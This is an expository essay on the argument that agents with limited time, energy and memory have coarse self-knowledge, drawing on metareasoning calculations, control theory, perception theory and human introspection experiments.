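# Why capable agents may know little about their own workings: the argument from limited resources

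## What coarse self-knowledge is and how the argument for it runs

A person can report a state of her own mind while knowing almost nothing about the brain processes behind it. Suppose a player at a pub quiz writes down "Canberra" and tells her teammates that she is only fairly sure. They can weigh her doubt against the confidence of a teammate who prefers Sydney. But she can't tell them which neurons make her unsure, what region of her brain they are in, or how fast they fire.

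One explanation of this gap is that brains and machines have limited time, energy and memory. A running account of their own machinery would use up some of each and would seldom help them do anything better, so capable agents, on this view, carry simplified models of themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2024), in *Cesta k inteligencii* (in English, "A Route to Intelligence: Oversimplify and Self-monitor"), similarly asked whether features of human consciousness are solutions to design problems. If this explanation is right, it may help explain why people struggle to account for their own sensations. It also bears on how much anyone can learn from an AI system's reports about itself.

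A *self-model* is information inside a system that represents the system itself and that the system uses to act, predict or report. An *implementation detail* is a fact about the mechanism that carries out a mental function, such as which neurons or activations (the internal numerical values of an artificial neural network) are involved. *Coarse self-knowledge* keeps a few useful summary variables and omits the implementation details. It can still be accurate about what it includes. A car's dashboard is coarse because it shows the fuel level but not the timing of the injectors. *Distorted* self-knowledge represents the system as having features it lacks, as if the dashboard showed a second fuel tank in a car with only one. Self-knowledge is *absent* where the system doesn't represent a feature at all, as when the dashboard has no gauge for tyre wear.

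A small artificial example shows how little a useful self-model can contain. Dołęga's *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* describes a pair of neural networks that Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans built in 2010. The first network learns to detect whether a visual stimulus is present, and the second bets, high or low, on whether the first is right. The second network's hidden units compare the first's inputs with its outputs, unit by unit, and two output units turn the pattern of mismatches into a wager. The comparison contains some detail, but the second network outputs only "high" or "low", which is about as much as the quiz player gives her teammates.

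### What counts as introspection

Definitions of introspection vary, and some would settle whether machines can introspect before anyone had examined one. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, offer a deliberately broad definition. They say a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a form it can use to guide its behavior. Someone who notices that she wants to start an argument, and leaves the room, has introspected in this sense, and animals and machines could do so too.

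The method is to imagine a "minimal mind", with perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection, and to ask what introspective device an engineer might add. The engineer has to decide how directly the device picks up the states it represents, whether its output resembles a sensation or a belief, and how far the rest of the mind can alter how it works. Some options are strange, such as a very indirect device that monitors a person's raised voice and other people's frightened faces, and makes her literally see red when she is angry.

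The engineer also chooses what the device represents its targets *as*. Kammerer and Frankish describe a "neuralist", a creature whose introspection presents its states as dopamine levels and the firing rates of particular pathways. Their definition allows this because it requires the device to represent mental states, but not to represent them as mental.

That permission matters because it lets the neuralist leave open whether introspection can reach implementation details. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) remark that a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would intuitively not be introspection, because the state is too low-level. They add that one could amend their definition to rule it out. Introspection would then miss implementation details by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

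In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar objects that the broad definition is too general to define a subject of research. He draws an analogy with "bistrospection", the process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. Aliens who mistake an Indian restaurant for a fuel cache are bistrospecting, and so is a person who looks up places to eat on a phone. The only problem with this definition is that its instances have so little in common that studying some of them teaches us nothing about the rest.

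Stoljar also argues that the definition covers a case Kammerer and Frankish want to exclude. They say that a scientist who works out her own mental states from brain images is not introspecting, because with current technology this method would not usually supply information for controlling behaviour as it happens. Stoljar points to Jonas Salk, who tested his polio vaccine on himself and presumably acted on what he learned about his body. Someone could do the same with evidence about her mind, and the definition would cover this case, though it would be unusual.

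Stoljar restricts introspection to conscious mental states, and to processes distinctive of the first person, meaning different from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people. Requiring a distinctive process helps when comparing people, animals and machines, but requiring consciousness makes the comparison harder, because one would have to decide whether a robot is conscious before asking what it can detect about itself. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) avoids this difficulty by referring to "internal states" instead of mental ones. A workable compromise is to define *introspection* as a system's representing its own current internal states from the inside, in a form it can use. This definition doesn't resolve Stoljar's deeper worry that a person's ignorance of her neurons and a robot's ignorance of its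 circuits may have no common explanation.

The usual way to explain "from the inside" is through *privileged access*, meaning information about a system's states that the system has and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as its example. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behavior, while other people have to go by what you do and say. Song and colleagues turn the idea into a test for AI, under which a system introspects if its way of getting information about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then report correctly that he has a fever, but this isn't introspection by their test, because anyone else in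 the room could read the same thermometer.

Privileged access may still not be enough for introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that everything a language model does depends on its hidden states, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They also require the system to represent its states *as* its own, not just let them drive its output. Behaviour alone can hardly show that a system meets this demanding standard.

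The man with the thermometer has *theoretical self-knowledge*, knowledge of one's own workings gained as an outsider would gain it, from science, documents or instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists psychology textbooks, mirrors and readouts of brain activity among its sources. A neuroscientist may know a lot about how the visual cortex works and still find none of it when she looks inward. The argument from limited resources is about what she finds by looking inward and doesn't limit what she can learn from a textbook.

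### The argument and what would count against it

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Tracking implementation details costs an agent resources that it could spend on something else.
2. Those details seldom improve what the agent does.
3. The process that shapes the agent responds to costs and benefits, keeping what pays and dropping what does not.
4. So a capable agent will have coarse self-knowledge.

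An agent needs extra resources to know its own workings because the details, though already inside it, are not yet anywhere it can use them. Dennett illustrates this with ordinary programming. A programmer who wants to follow a program's intermediate steps has to write a print-out routine and connect it to whatever it is supposed to report. Dennett calls this a "nontrivial additional provision". A system that got such information with almost no extra resources would be evidence against this premise. Kammerer and Frankish mention two mild cases. A personal computer can easily monitor how much memory it is using and keep track of when its files changed. People, by contrast, do not seem able to introspect how much energy a train of thought uses or when they formed a belief. Some machines may therefore need only a tiny amount of extra resources to monitor themselves, and an argument that works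 for brains could be much weaker for them.

Analogies are the usual support for the claim that details seldom help. Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, likens the brain's view of itself to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful to people who don't need to know how the computer works. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, imagines a robot looking at a red square and thinks it may have "little need to model all the details" of its complicated causal relation to the square. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is a measurement. The claim would be doubtful if agents with access to their own details regularly outperformed otherwise similar agents that had only summaries, and by enough to outweigh the resources that access uses. Kammerer and Frankish, however, think it would be strange if introspection already exploited every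 useful pattern in our minds, and they cite work suggesting that artificial systems exposed to attack may benefit from several independent self-monitors trained on the same processes.

The third premise is about *design pressure*, meaning whatever makes a design process keep some features and drop others, such as natural selection, a training signal or an engineer's budget. The premise can fail in more than one way. Evolution does not always find the best solution, as Kammerer and Frankish note. A training signal that rewards only correct answers does not penalize wasted memory. And the programmer's print-out routine can survive because it helps the programmer, even if it does nothing for the program. It would count against the premise if a system kept resource-intensive detail it had no use for, or lacked detail that would clearly be worth the resources.

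Dennett himself offers a rival explanation of the same facts. He accepts that the brain may simplify its activities for its own use, but suggests that a more interesting pressure comes from other people, who need practical access to what is going on in our minds. He draws a comparison with Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in the South Pacific, which has ninety distinct speech sounds and thousands of verb inflections. The linguist Stephen Levinson attributes this complexity to isolation, since the language was never simplified by outsiders having to learn it. Dennett speculates that the vocabulary we use to describe our minds to one another, by contrast, was simplified by constant use between people. He adds that a human being raised without any company would have an inner life less accessible to the rest of us. If communication is the main cause, an artificial agent with ample memory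 might still describe itself coarsely because it has to talk to people, while a solitary one might not.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the agent will lack detailed self-knowledge, which is compatible with its having none. The argument for coarse self-knowledge needs a further premise, that some summaries are useful enough to justify the resources they use. Chalmers takes this to be true of any intelligent system. If the system judges that it is in danger, it will help for it to represent that it has made this judgment. Kammerer and Frankish are more cautious and say that a vast range of possible minds would have no use for introspection. Perhaps "capable" agents are just those that would benefit from such summaries, but then part of the argument depends on how "capable" is defined. The premises also don't show that self-knowledge will be distorted. Kammerer and Frankish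 allow that some misdescriptions of one's own states might be adaptive, but that would need a separate argument.

The clearest evidence against the conclusion would be a capable agent that constantly tracks its own implementation details and makes good use of them. An agent with *on-demand access*, which can look up a detail about itself when needed without tracking it all the time, is a more awkward case for the argument. It uses few resources on continuous monitoring, as the argument predicts, but it is hardly ignorant of its workings in the way the quiz player is.

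Detailed self-knowledge may still be possible, even if it does not benefit an agent enough to justify the memory and computation it takes. Nothing in the description of the neuralist seems contradictory. Even if no system can keep a complete and current record of itself, because the record would have to include itself, an agent could leave that part out and still know far more about its mechanisms than people do. A single system with a given piece of self-knowledge would prove that such knowledge is possible, but to show that it is worth the resources, one would also have to show that the system does better for having it. That balance may change if memory and computation become plentiful enough.

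### The hard problem and the meta-problem

Philosophers are interested in coarse self-knowledge largely because of the problem of consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious, in Chalmers's term, if there is something it is like to be that system. The *hard problem* is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to such experience. Chalmers contrasts it with "easy" problems such as explaining memory or verbal report, where we know to look for a mechanism that performs the function. One could apparently explain every function and still wonder why any of it feels like something. The *meta-problem* is to explain why we think there is a hard problem, and why people say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Because saying such things is behaviour, the meta-problem is strictly one of the easy problems.

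Coarse self-knowledge seems to explain part of why people find consciousness puzzling, which is what Chalmers calls the meta-problem. A person whose self-model leaves out her neurons will notice a pain or a patch of red, but not the mechanism that produces it. Chalmers says that many attempts to solve the meta-problem rely on this point, but he thinks it isn't enough. He discusses the philosopher David Armstrong's analogy of a woman whose head is hidden by a sheet, so that she appears to the audience to be headless. Usually, failing to see a head doesn't make people think they see that there is none. Chalmers adds that he might have no idea how the processes on his computer work, yet they don't seem non-physical to him. Something more has to explain why experience does. Candidates include a tendency to attribute simple, irreducible qualities to our own states, and Michael Graziano's proposal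 that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention.

The argument from limited resources is neutral on *illusionism*, the view that consciousness is or involves a kind of introspective illusion. A coarse model can leave out detail and still describe something real. Chalmers rejects illusionism and regards the meta-problem as everybody's problem. Frankish accepts illusionism, but in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) he still treats it as an open question whether what we call conscious experience involves real phenomenal qualities or only the illusion of them. Chalmers notes that a person who believes consciousness is non-physical, and that introspection reveals its full nature, can still agree that the physical mechanisms are hidden from view. Illusionists need the further claim that introspection misdescribes what it finds, and limits on time, energy and memory do not establish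 that.

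## How much of itself a limited agent should track: a worked calculation

Whether an agent should monitor its own machinery is partly a question of arithmetic, which computer scientists worked out for another purpose. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which ones to examine and when to stop and move. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated that choice as a decision with its own benefits and drawbacks. Researchers call their approach *rational metareasoning*, which means reasoning about which reasoning to do.

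Its central quantity is the *value of computation*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition: the expected improvement in a decision from carrying out a computation and continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. For an agent that will do one computation and then act, this becomes:

value of computation = (expected value of the best choice after computing) − (expected value of the best choice now) − (cost of computing)

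The agent gains from a computation only when the result changes its choice. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), calls a position in a game "irrelevant" if no change in its estimated value could alter which move looks best. He wrote an Othello program that repeatedly chose the computation whose benefit most outweighed the time it took, and stopped when none was worth doing. It won six of eight games, a small sample, against a standard program searching six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

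Reading an internal variable takes computation, and an agent that tracks the variable repeats that computation before every decision. Over a thousand decisions, the agent uses those resources a thousand times and gets a thousand benefits, many of them zero. Dividing both totals by a thousand gives the rule that *an agent should track a variable only if the expected benefit per decision exceeds the resources used per decision*. The rule assumes that the agent makes good use of what it reads and that one scale can measure both benefit and resource use. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. It counts checking whether an action worked as a use of resources, because every check adds delay.

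### Four variables and a delivery robot

The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot can track four facts about itself, and tracking each one uses 0.2 units per decision, where a unit might be a second of working time. Motor temperature illustrates how to calculate the benefit of tracking a fact. Suppose the motor is overheating in one decision out of twenty, and slowing down saves 6 units each time. Without the temperature reading, the robot would drive at full speed, so the reading's average benefit is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 units per decision.

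| Variable | Benefit per decision | Net benefit at a cost of 0.2 | Net benefit at a cost of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 5 | 4.8 | 4.98 |
| Confidence in its estimated position | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Motor temperature | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Voltage at one circuit board | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

If tracking each internal detail subtracts 0.2 from the benefit, the robot should track battery charge, confidence and temperature, for a net benefit of 5.7, and ignore the voltage. Adding the voltage would reduce the total only to 5.6, so tracking slightly more than necessary does little harm. But a machine has many internal details, and tracking twenty-nine useless ones would subtract 5.8, which is more than the entire net benefit.

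If the cost falls to 0.02, the voltage becomes worth tracking and the net benefit rises to 6.32. A lower cost of memory and computation therefore favours more detailed self-models, as the argument from limited resources implies. But a detail with a benefit of only 0.001 is still not worth tracking, and a large machine may have millions of such details.

If tracking the voltage again uses resources worth 0.2 units per decision, the robot's own gain of 0.1 does not justify it. But an overseer, such as an engineer who wants the readings for safety checks, might value them at 0.5 units. The combined gain is then 0.6, so the engineer has reason to cover the shortfall, perhaps by adding memory or by rewarding accurate voltage reports during training. The robot then has a more detailed self-model than its own deliveries justify. Readings that go straight into a log the robot never uses, even to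 make a report, are not part of its self-model.

The rule applies to implementation details and summaries alike. Under it, a single voltage is worth tracking if enough depends on it, while a summary that changes no decisions is not. The calculation therefore supports coarse self-knowledge only if details are usually worth less than summaries. That depends on the particular agent and its tasks, so a formula alone can't settle it.

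### Constant tracking, sampling and looking things up

Some details rarely matter. Suppose a fault in one memory chip occurs about once in 10,000 decisions, and catching it saves 1,000 units. The chip's error count is then worth 0.1 units per decision, the same as the voltage, but constant tracking uses 0.2. Over 10,000 decisions the robot would use 2,000 units to save 1,000. Tracking would be worthwhile only if catching the fault saved more than 2,000 units.

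The robot could instead sample the error count at every hundredth decision, which would use 20 units in all. Or it could rely on on-demand access, with a crude alarm that prompts it to look up the count when something seems wrong. If the alarm uses 0.01 units per decision, each look-up uses 5, and the alarm goes off ten times falsely and once for the real fault, the total is 155 units.

The best policy depends on how long the fault lasts. The table compares a fault that does all its damage in one decision with one that does 1 unit of damage per decision for 1,000 decisions unless the robot intervenes.

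| Policy | Net gain over 10,000 decisions, sudden fault | Net gain over 10,000 decisions, lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tracking | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Reading every hundredth decision | −10 | +930 |
| Look-up after an alarm | +845 | +845 |

Sampling nearly always misses the sudden fault, but it finds the lasting one after fifty decisions on average. This is one reason software engineers often sample a running program instead of recording every step. The figures for on-demand access assume an alarm that never misses a fault. With the resource use assumed here, on-demand access would still be worthwhile if the alarm caught only about one fault in six.

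The alarm is a coarse form of self-knowledge. Even an agent with excellent access to its own details needs a summary that takes few resources and indicates when to look and roughly where, so on-demand access makes good summaries more valuable. The details must also still be there when the agent looks, and many internal states vanish within moments unless something stores them.

Looking up a variable afresh each time is wasteful if the variable matters all the time. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system uses energy each time it reconstructs the same useful information, while one that preserves the information can reuse it. For this reason, battery charge probably belongs in the robot's standing self-model, even if the robot could look it up.

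### When the benefits don't add up

A variable's benefit often depends on what else the robot tracks, which the calculations so far leave out. Suppose the robot could track the current it sends to a wheel motor and the speed at which the wheel turns. A mismatch between the two would reveal a worn bearing, which neither number reveals on its own, and catching the wear is worth 1 unit per decision. Tracking either number alone has no benefit and subtracts 0.2 units, so a robot that judged them separately would drop both and miss a net gain of 0.6 units.

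Deliberation has a similar problem. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied a short-sighted agent that considers only whether one more computation would be worthwhile. It tends to stop too early, because changing its mind may take several results. They also proved that the ideal agent would continue computing whenever the short-sighted agent does, so by this standard the short-sighted agent never stops too late. An engineer who tests the usefulness of internal details one at a time could underrate them in the same way.

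Overlap has the opposite effect. If motor temperature and motor current both indicate the same overheating, each might be worth 0.3 alone and the pair 0.32. The second gauge the engineer adds is then worth only 0.02 more.

The benefit also depends on what else the agent could do. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent has a risky option worth either −1.5 or 1.5, a safer option worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback of known value. It can check what an uncertain option is worth, but we assume it has time to check only one. If the fallback is worth 0, checking the risky option brings an expected gain of 0.25, before subtracting the resources used to check. Checking the safer option brings nothing, since the agent would choose it even at its worst. If the fallback is worth 1, checking the risky option still brings 0.25, but checking the safer one now brings 0.375, because the agent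 can take the fallback if the safer option turns out to be worth only 0.25. Similarly, a battery gauge is worth little to a robot with no charger within reach.

The resources needed to track several variables may not be the sum of those needed to track each one separately, either. If a monitoring system uses 0.5 units to run and another 0.01 for each variable, tracking battery charge alone justifies building it. Voltage is then worth tracking too, because it adds only 0.01.

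One bound holds despite the complications about benefits. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations an ideal agent performs can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. Similarly, the number of variables an agent should track can't exceed the value of complete self-knowledge divided by the utility lost to tracking each one, because no set of variables can be worth more than knowing everything relevant. If complete self-knowledge would be worth 6.4 units per decision to the robot, it should never track more than 32 variables when tracking each one loses 0.2 units, or 320 when it loses 0.02, however the variables interact.

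The calculation also takes resources. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so a robot that tried to find it before each delivery might never set out. Russell and Wefald's idea of *bounded optimality*, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) develops, avoids this problem by judging whole programs. The best program is the one that performs best in its environment among all those the agent's hardware can run. An engineer, a training process or natural selection can make this choice beforehand, so the agent never needs to represent what it leaves out.

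### Does good control require a detailed model?

Control theory can seem to require more self-knowledge than this. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. Read quickly, the title suggests that an agent that controls itself well must contain a detailed model of itself.

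Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only regulators that are not, in Conant and Ashby's words, "unnecessarily complex". Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) note in *Impossibility Results in AI* that it concerns optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. The theorem also uses "model" in a weak sense. Roughly, the regulator has to behave like a coarse-grained version of the system, which can lump many of the system's states together, so the theorem sets no minimum level of detail. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) questions whether the theorem has much bearing on neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

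Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem with a different notion of model. They consider an agent, its environment, and a set of "good" joint states. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the pair never leaves this set. An observer can then interpret the agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany *x* on paths that stay in the set. As the agent acts and receives input, these beliefs change as a sensible reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget what it no longer needs.

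These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. Both satisfy the theorem, so Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator should always start with building a model.

Their theorem yields a model of the environment even when the good set consists of conditions of the agent itself, such as a safe body temperature. An animal that keeps itself warm must therefore have a model of its surroundings, in this thin sense. The theorem doesn't establish whether the animal has a model of its own body, let alone of its brain.

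Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, offers a more direct account of what a planner can leave out. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues called a model *value-equivalent* to the real environment if planning with it produces the same estimates of value, for a given set of policies and value functions. Such a model can omit any detail of the environment that never affects those estimates. An earlier example is MuZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2019, which planned its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games using a learned internal state. Its training required this state to predict rewards, the eventual outcome and promising moves, but not to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at the three board games, although AlphaZero planned with rules its designers had supplied.

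MuZero shows that a very capable planner doesn't need a full model of what it plans about. It doesn't show that planners discard surplus detail, because the training objective didn't penalize irrelevant information in the internal state. MuZero also modeled games, not itself. But a robot could plan with a value-equivalent model of itself, one that predicts its range but doesn't represent its battery's chemistry. Grimm and colleagues showed that the more policies and value functions a model has to serve, the fewer models qualify, until only an accurate one remains.

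### Fitness, truth and the number of goals

A dispute about perception also concerns how many purposes a representation has to serve. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perceptions tuned to survival and reproduction over those that depict the world accurately. He likens perception to a computer desktop, the comparison that Dennett uses for the brain's view of itself. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) stress that such an interface reduces the information an organism needs and the time and energy it spends getting it.

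Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compare a strategy that estimates the true state of the world with one that just maximizes expected payoff, and prove that the payoff strategy generally wins. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues illustrate the reasoning in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) with a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If the frog can distinguish only a few levels of salinity, it does best to perceive pools as good or bad for eggs. Very fresh and very salty water then look the same to it, because both kill the eggs.

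Berke and colleagues think this depends on the frog having a single goal. Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. It then needs to tell fresh pools from salty ones, which it can't do if it perceives pools only as "good for eggs" or "bad for eggs". It also can't change its perceptual system whenever its goal changes. In Berke and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, agents reproduced according to the payoffs they had earned, and the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

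Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, derives both results from one principle. If an organism must use the same perceptual system for all its tasks, the best system preserves exactly the distinctions those tasks require. Merging two states of the world causes errors if some task treats them differently and is harmless otherwise. With a single task, the best system is Hoffman's interface, and with many tasks it approaches accuracy. When capacity is limited, the most frequent and important tasks get most of it.

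This work carries over fairly naturally to self-perception, though none of it is about that. If payoffs alone shaped self-models, an animal might have an internal signal that meant "temperature bad" without representing whether it was too hot or too cold. Such a signal would be coarse but not distorted. The theorem about payoffs doesn't establish the stronger claim, which a thoroughgoing interface theorist could make, that beliefs or pains are useful icons with nothing much like them in the brain. The temperature signal also has a practical defect. Dalla Riva cites Anderson's objection that an animal keeping its body in balance has to know in which direction it has strayed, so even a single internal goal can require more than a signal of good or bad.

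If Berke and colleagues are right, agents with varied goals should have more accurate self-models, but only about differences that matter to some goal. An agent needs separate signals for hunger and thirst because they call for different actions, but it doesn't need to distinguish two patterns of neural firing that lead to the same actions in every situation. An agent that repairs itself has a goal that depends on finer facts, and robots have measurably benefited from models of their own bodies. But when tracking uses up resources, more goals don't guarantee more detail. A detail that serves only one goal in ten helps with only some of the agent's decisions, while tracking it constantly takes the same resources in all of them. The pressure towards accuracy also comes from having one fixed system for every purpose, so an agent that can look up different details for different tasks largely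 avoids it.

### Limits that hold at any budget

Some limits on self-knowledge apply no matter how much time or energy self-tracking takes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, observes that a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the agent. For example, a machine with 8 bits of memory has 256 possible memory states. If it reserves 6 bits for a self-model, the model has only 64 possible contents, so each must stand for four states of the machine on average. If it uses all 8 bits, it has no memory left for anything else, and the "model" is just the machine's state. Keeping the model current is also a problem, because recording the latest state changes that state.

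The difficulty is in describing the machine's complete current state. A description of its design can be complete, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

Physics gives a more general version of the limit. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) rules out any device that observes everything infallibly, and any method of prediction that is always right. A puzzle gives a rough idea of such results. If a machine can answer only "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", either answer is wrong.

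Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define awareness of a process as observing it and modelling it predictively, and assume that every process uses at least some minimum amount of a finite budget. A process aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on until the budget ran out, so no process is aware of itself. Other processes could watch it, but the whole group of watchers forms a larger process, which can't be aware of itself either.

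Brcic and Yampolskiy present the regress argument as a proof sketch, and it has a gap. The regress starts only if awareness of a process must include every part of it. A computer's memory monitor can count the memory it occupies itself without starting a regress, because it records only a total. The argument works against complete self-awareness but seems to have little force against coarse self-awareness. Brcic and Yampolskiy also leave open whether processes can be aware of each other in a circle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) relies on the same kind of incompleteness when it proposes agents that model themselves to judge, for instance, what extra computing power would be worth to them. Such an agent avoids circularity because it has limited resources and learns only an approximate model of itself.

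These limits rule out only a complete self-model, so they don't determine how coarse a self-model will be. All of them allow both the delivery robot with its three gauges and a machine that records everything about itself except the recorder.

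## Human introspection: what it leaves out and what more would cost

People are much more like the delivery robot with its three gauges than a machine that records everything about itself. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but if asked how she found it, she can usually say only "it just came to me". Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, take this example from the psychologist George Miller and add that it would be absurd to ask someone how much she relied on converging lines when she judged a distance.

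People can fail to notice their own brain activity even when someone interferes with it directly. *The Mind's Self-Portrait* (Wegner, 2003) describes how the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the motor cortex, which drives movement, in conscious patients. They made complex movements that looked deliberate, but they commonly said that they hadn't done anything and that Penfield had pulled the movement out of them. They noticed that they hadn't intended to move, but didn't notice the activity in their cortex.

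Almost everyone agrees that people are ignorant of their neurons, but psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people also misjudge the causes of their choices and even their current experience. Those errors matter here because explanations of human self-ignorance differ in which errors they predict.

### The reasons people give

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

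In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third agreed. But for some answers, many more students reported being influenced than probably were.

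Nisbett and Wilson also report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that compares self-knowledge with guesswork. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

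| Quality rated | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' answers closely matched the observers', whether right or wrong. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were using shared theories about what usually influences people. Both groups did well on intelligence, to the same degree, because their culture has clear ideas about what counts as a sign of it.

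Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their results may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. They also argue that agreement between participants and observers doesn't prove that people lack access to their own minds, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the reasons people gave may have been real causes too.

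More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the causes of a decision, not whether they could introspect the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately recall comparing the weave of two pairs without knowing that their position had biased the comparison. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a general refutation of introspection, but the experiment still shows that a person's self-model can omit something that affects her behaviour.

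*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect individual people giving false reasons. The experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were no better at spotting a switch between dissimilar faces.

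The explanations for switched and unswitched faces were equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman who replaced her. Others described the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of the real choice had survived. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. It shows that people sometimes invent reasons without realising it, but not that they always do. Poor memory for faces may also contribute, since a person who had forgotten the first face could only describe the one in her hand.

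### Errors about current experience

Nisbett and Wilson doubted only people's knowledge of their own mental processes. They thought people knew their current sensations and the focus of their attention with near certainty. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that most people make large and lasting mistakes even about their current experience, including when they reflect on it carefully.

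Schwitzgebel's clearest case is vision. Most people say that a wide area, perhaps a square foot of the desk, looks sharp to them all at once. But if they look straight ahead, hold an unseen playing card at arm's length just outside their field of view, and move it slowly towards the centre, most are surprised by how close it must come before they can identify it. Vision is precise only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel suspects that people overlook this because, whenever they wonder whether something looks clear, they look straight at it and find that it does.

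If he is right, people think they constantly track details that they actually pick up only when they look. The mistake is mostly harmless, because a glance is enough to get the missing detail. But the card test directly measures only what people can see, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that the brain might fill in experience beyond what the eyes provide. Nobody has an independent measurement of experience to compare with people's reports.

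Emotions are also hard to introspect. Schwitzgebel asks whether joy has one distinctive feeling or several, and where in the body, if anywhere, it is felt. He expects most readers to hesitate. He also describes reflecting sincerely and denying that he is angry about the dishes, even though his wife can see the anger in his face. He accepts that some reports are hard to get wrong, such as "I am having an experience of red" from someone looking at a red object in good light.

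He also observes that enough caution can turn error into mere ignorance. If Schwitzgebel is right, someone who insists that her whole visual field is sharp has distorted self-knowledge. The only difference between her and someone with merely coarse self-knowledge, who says she doesn't know how far the sharpness extends, may be that the first is more willing to guess.
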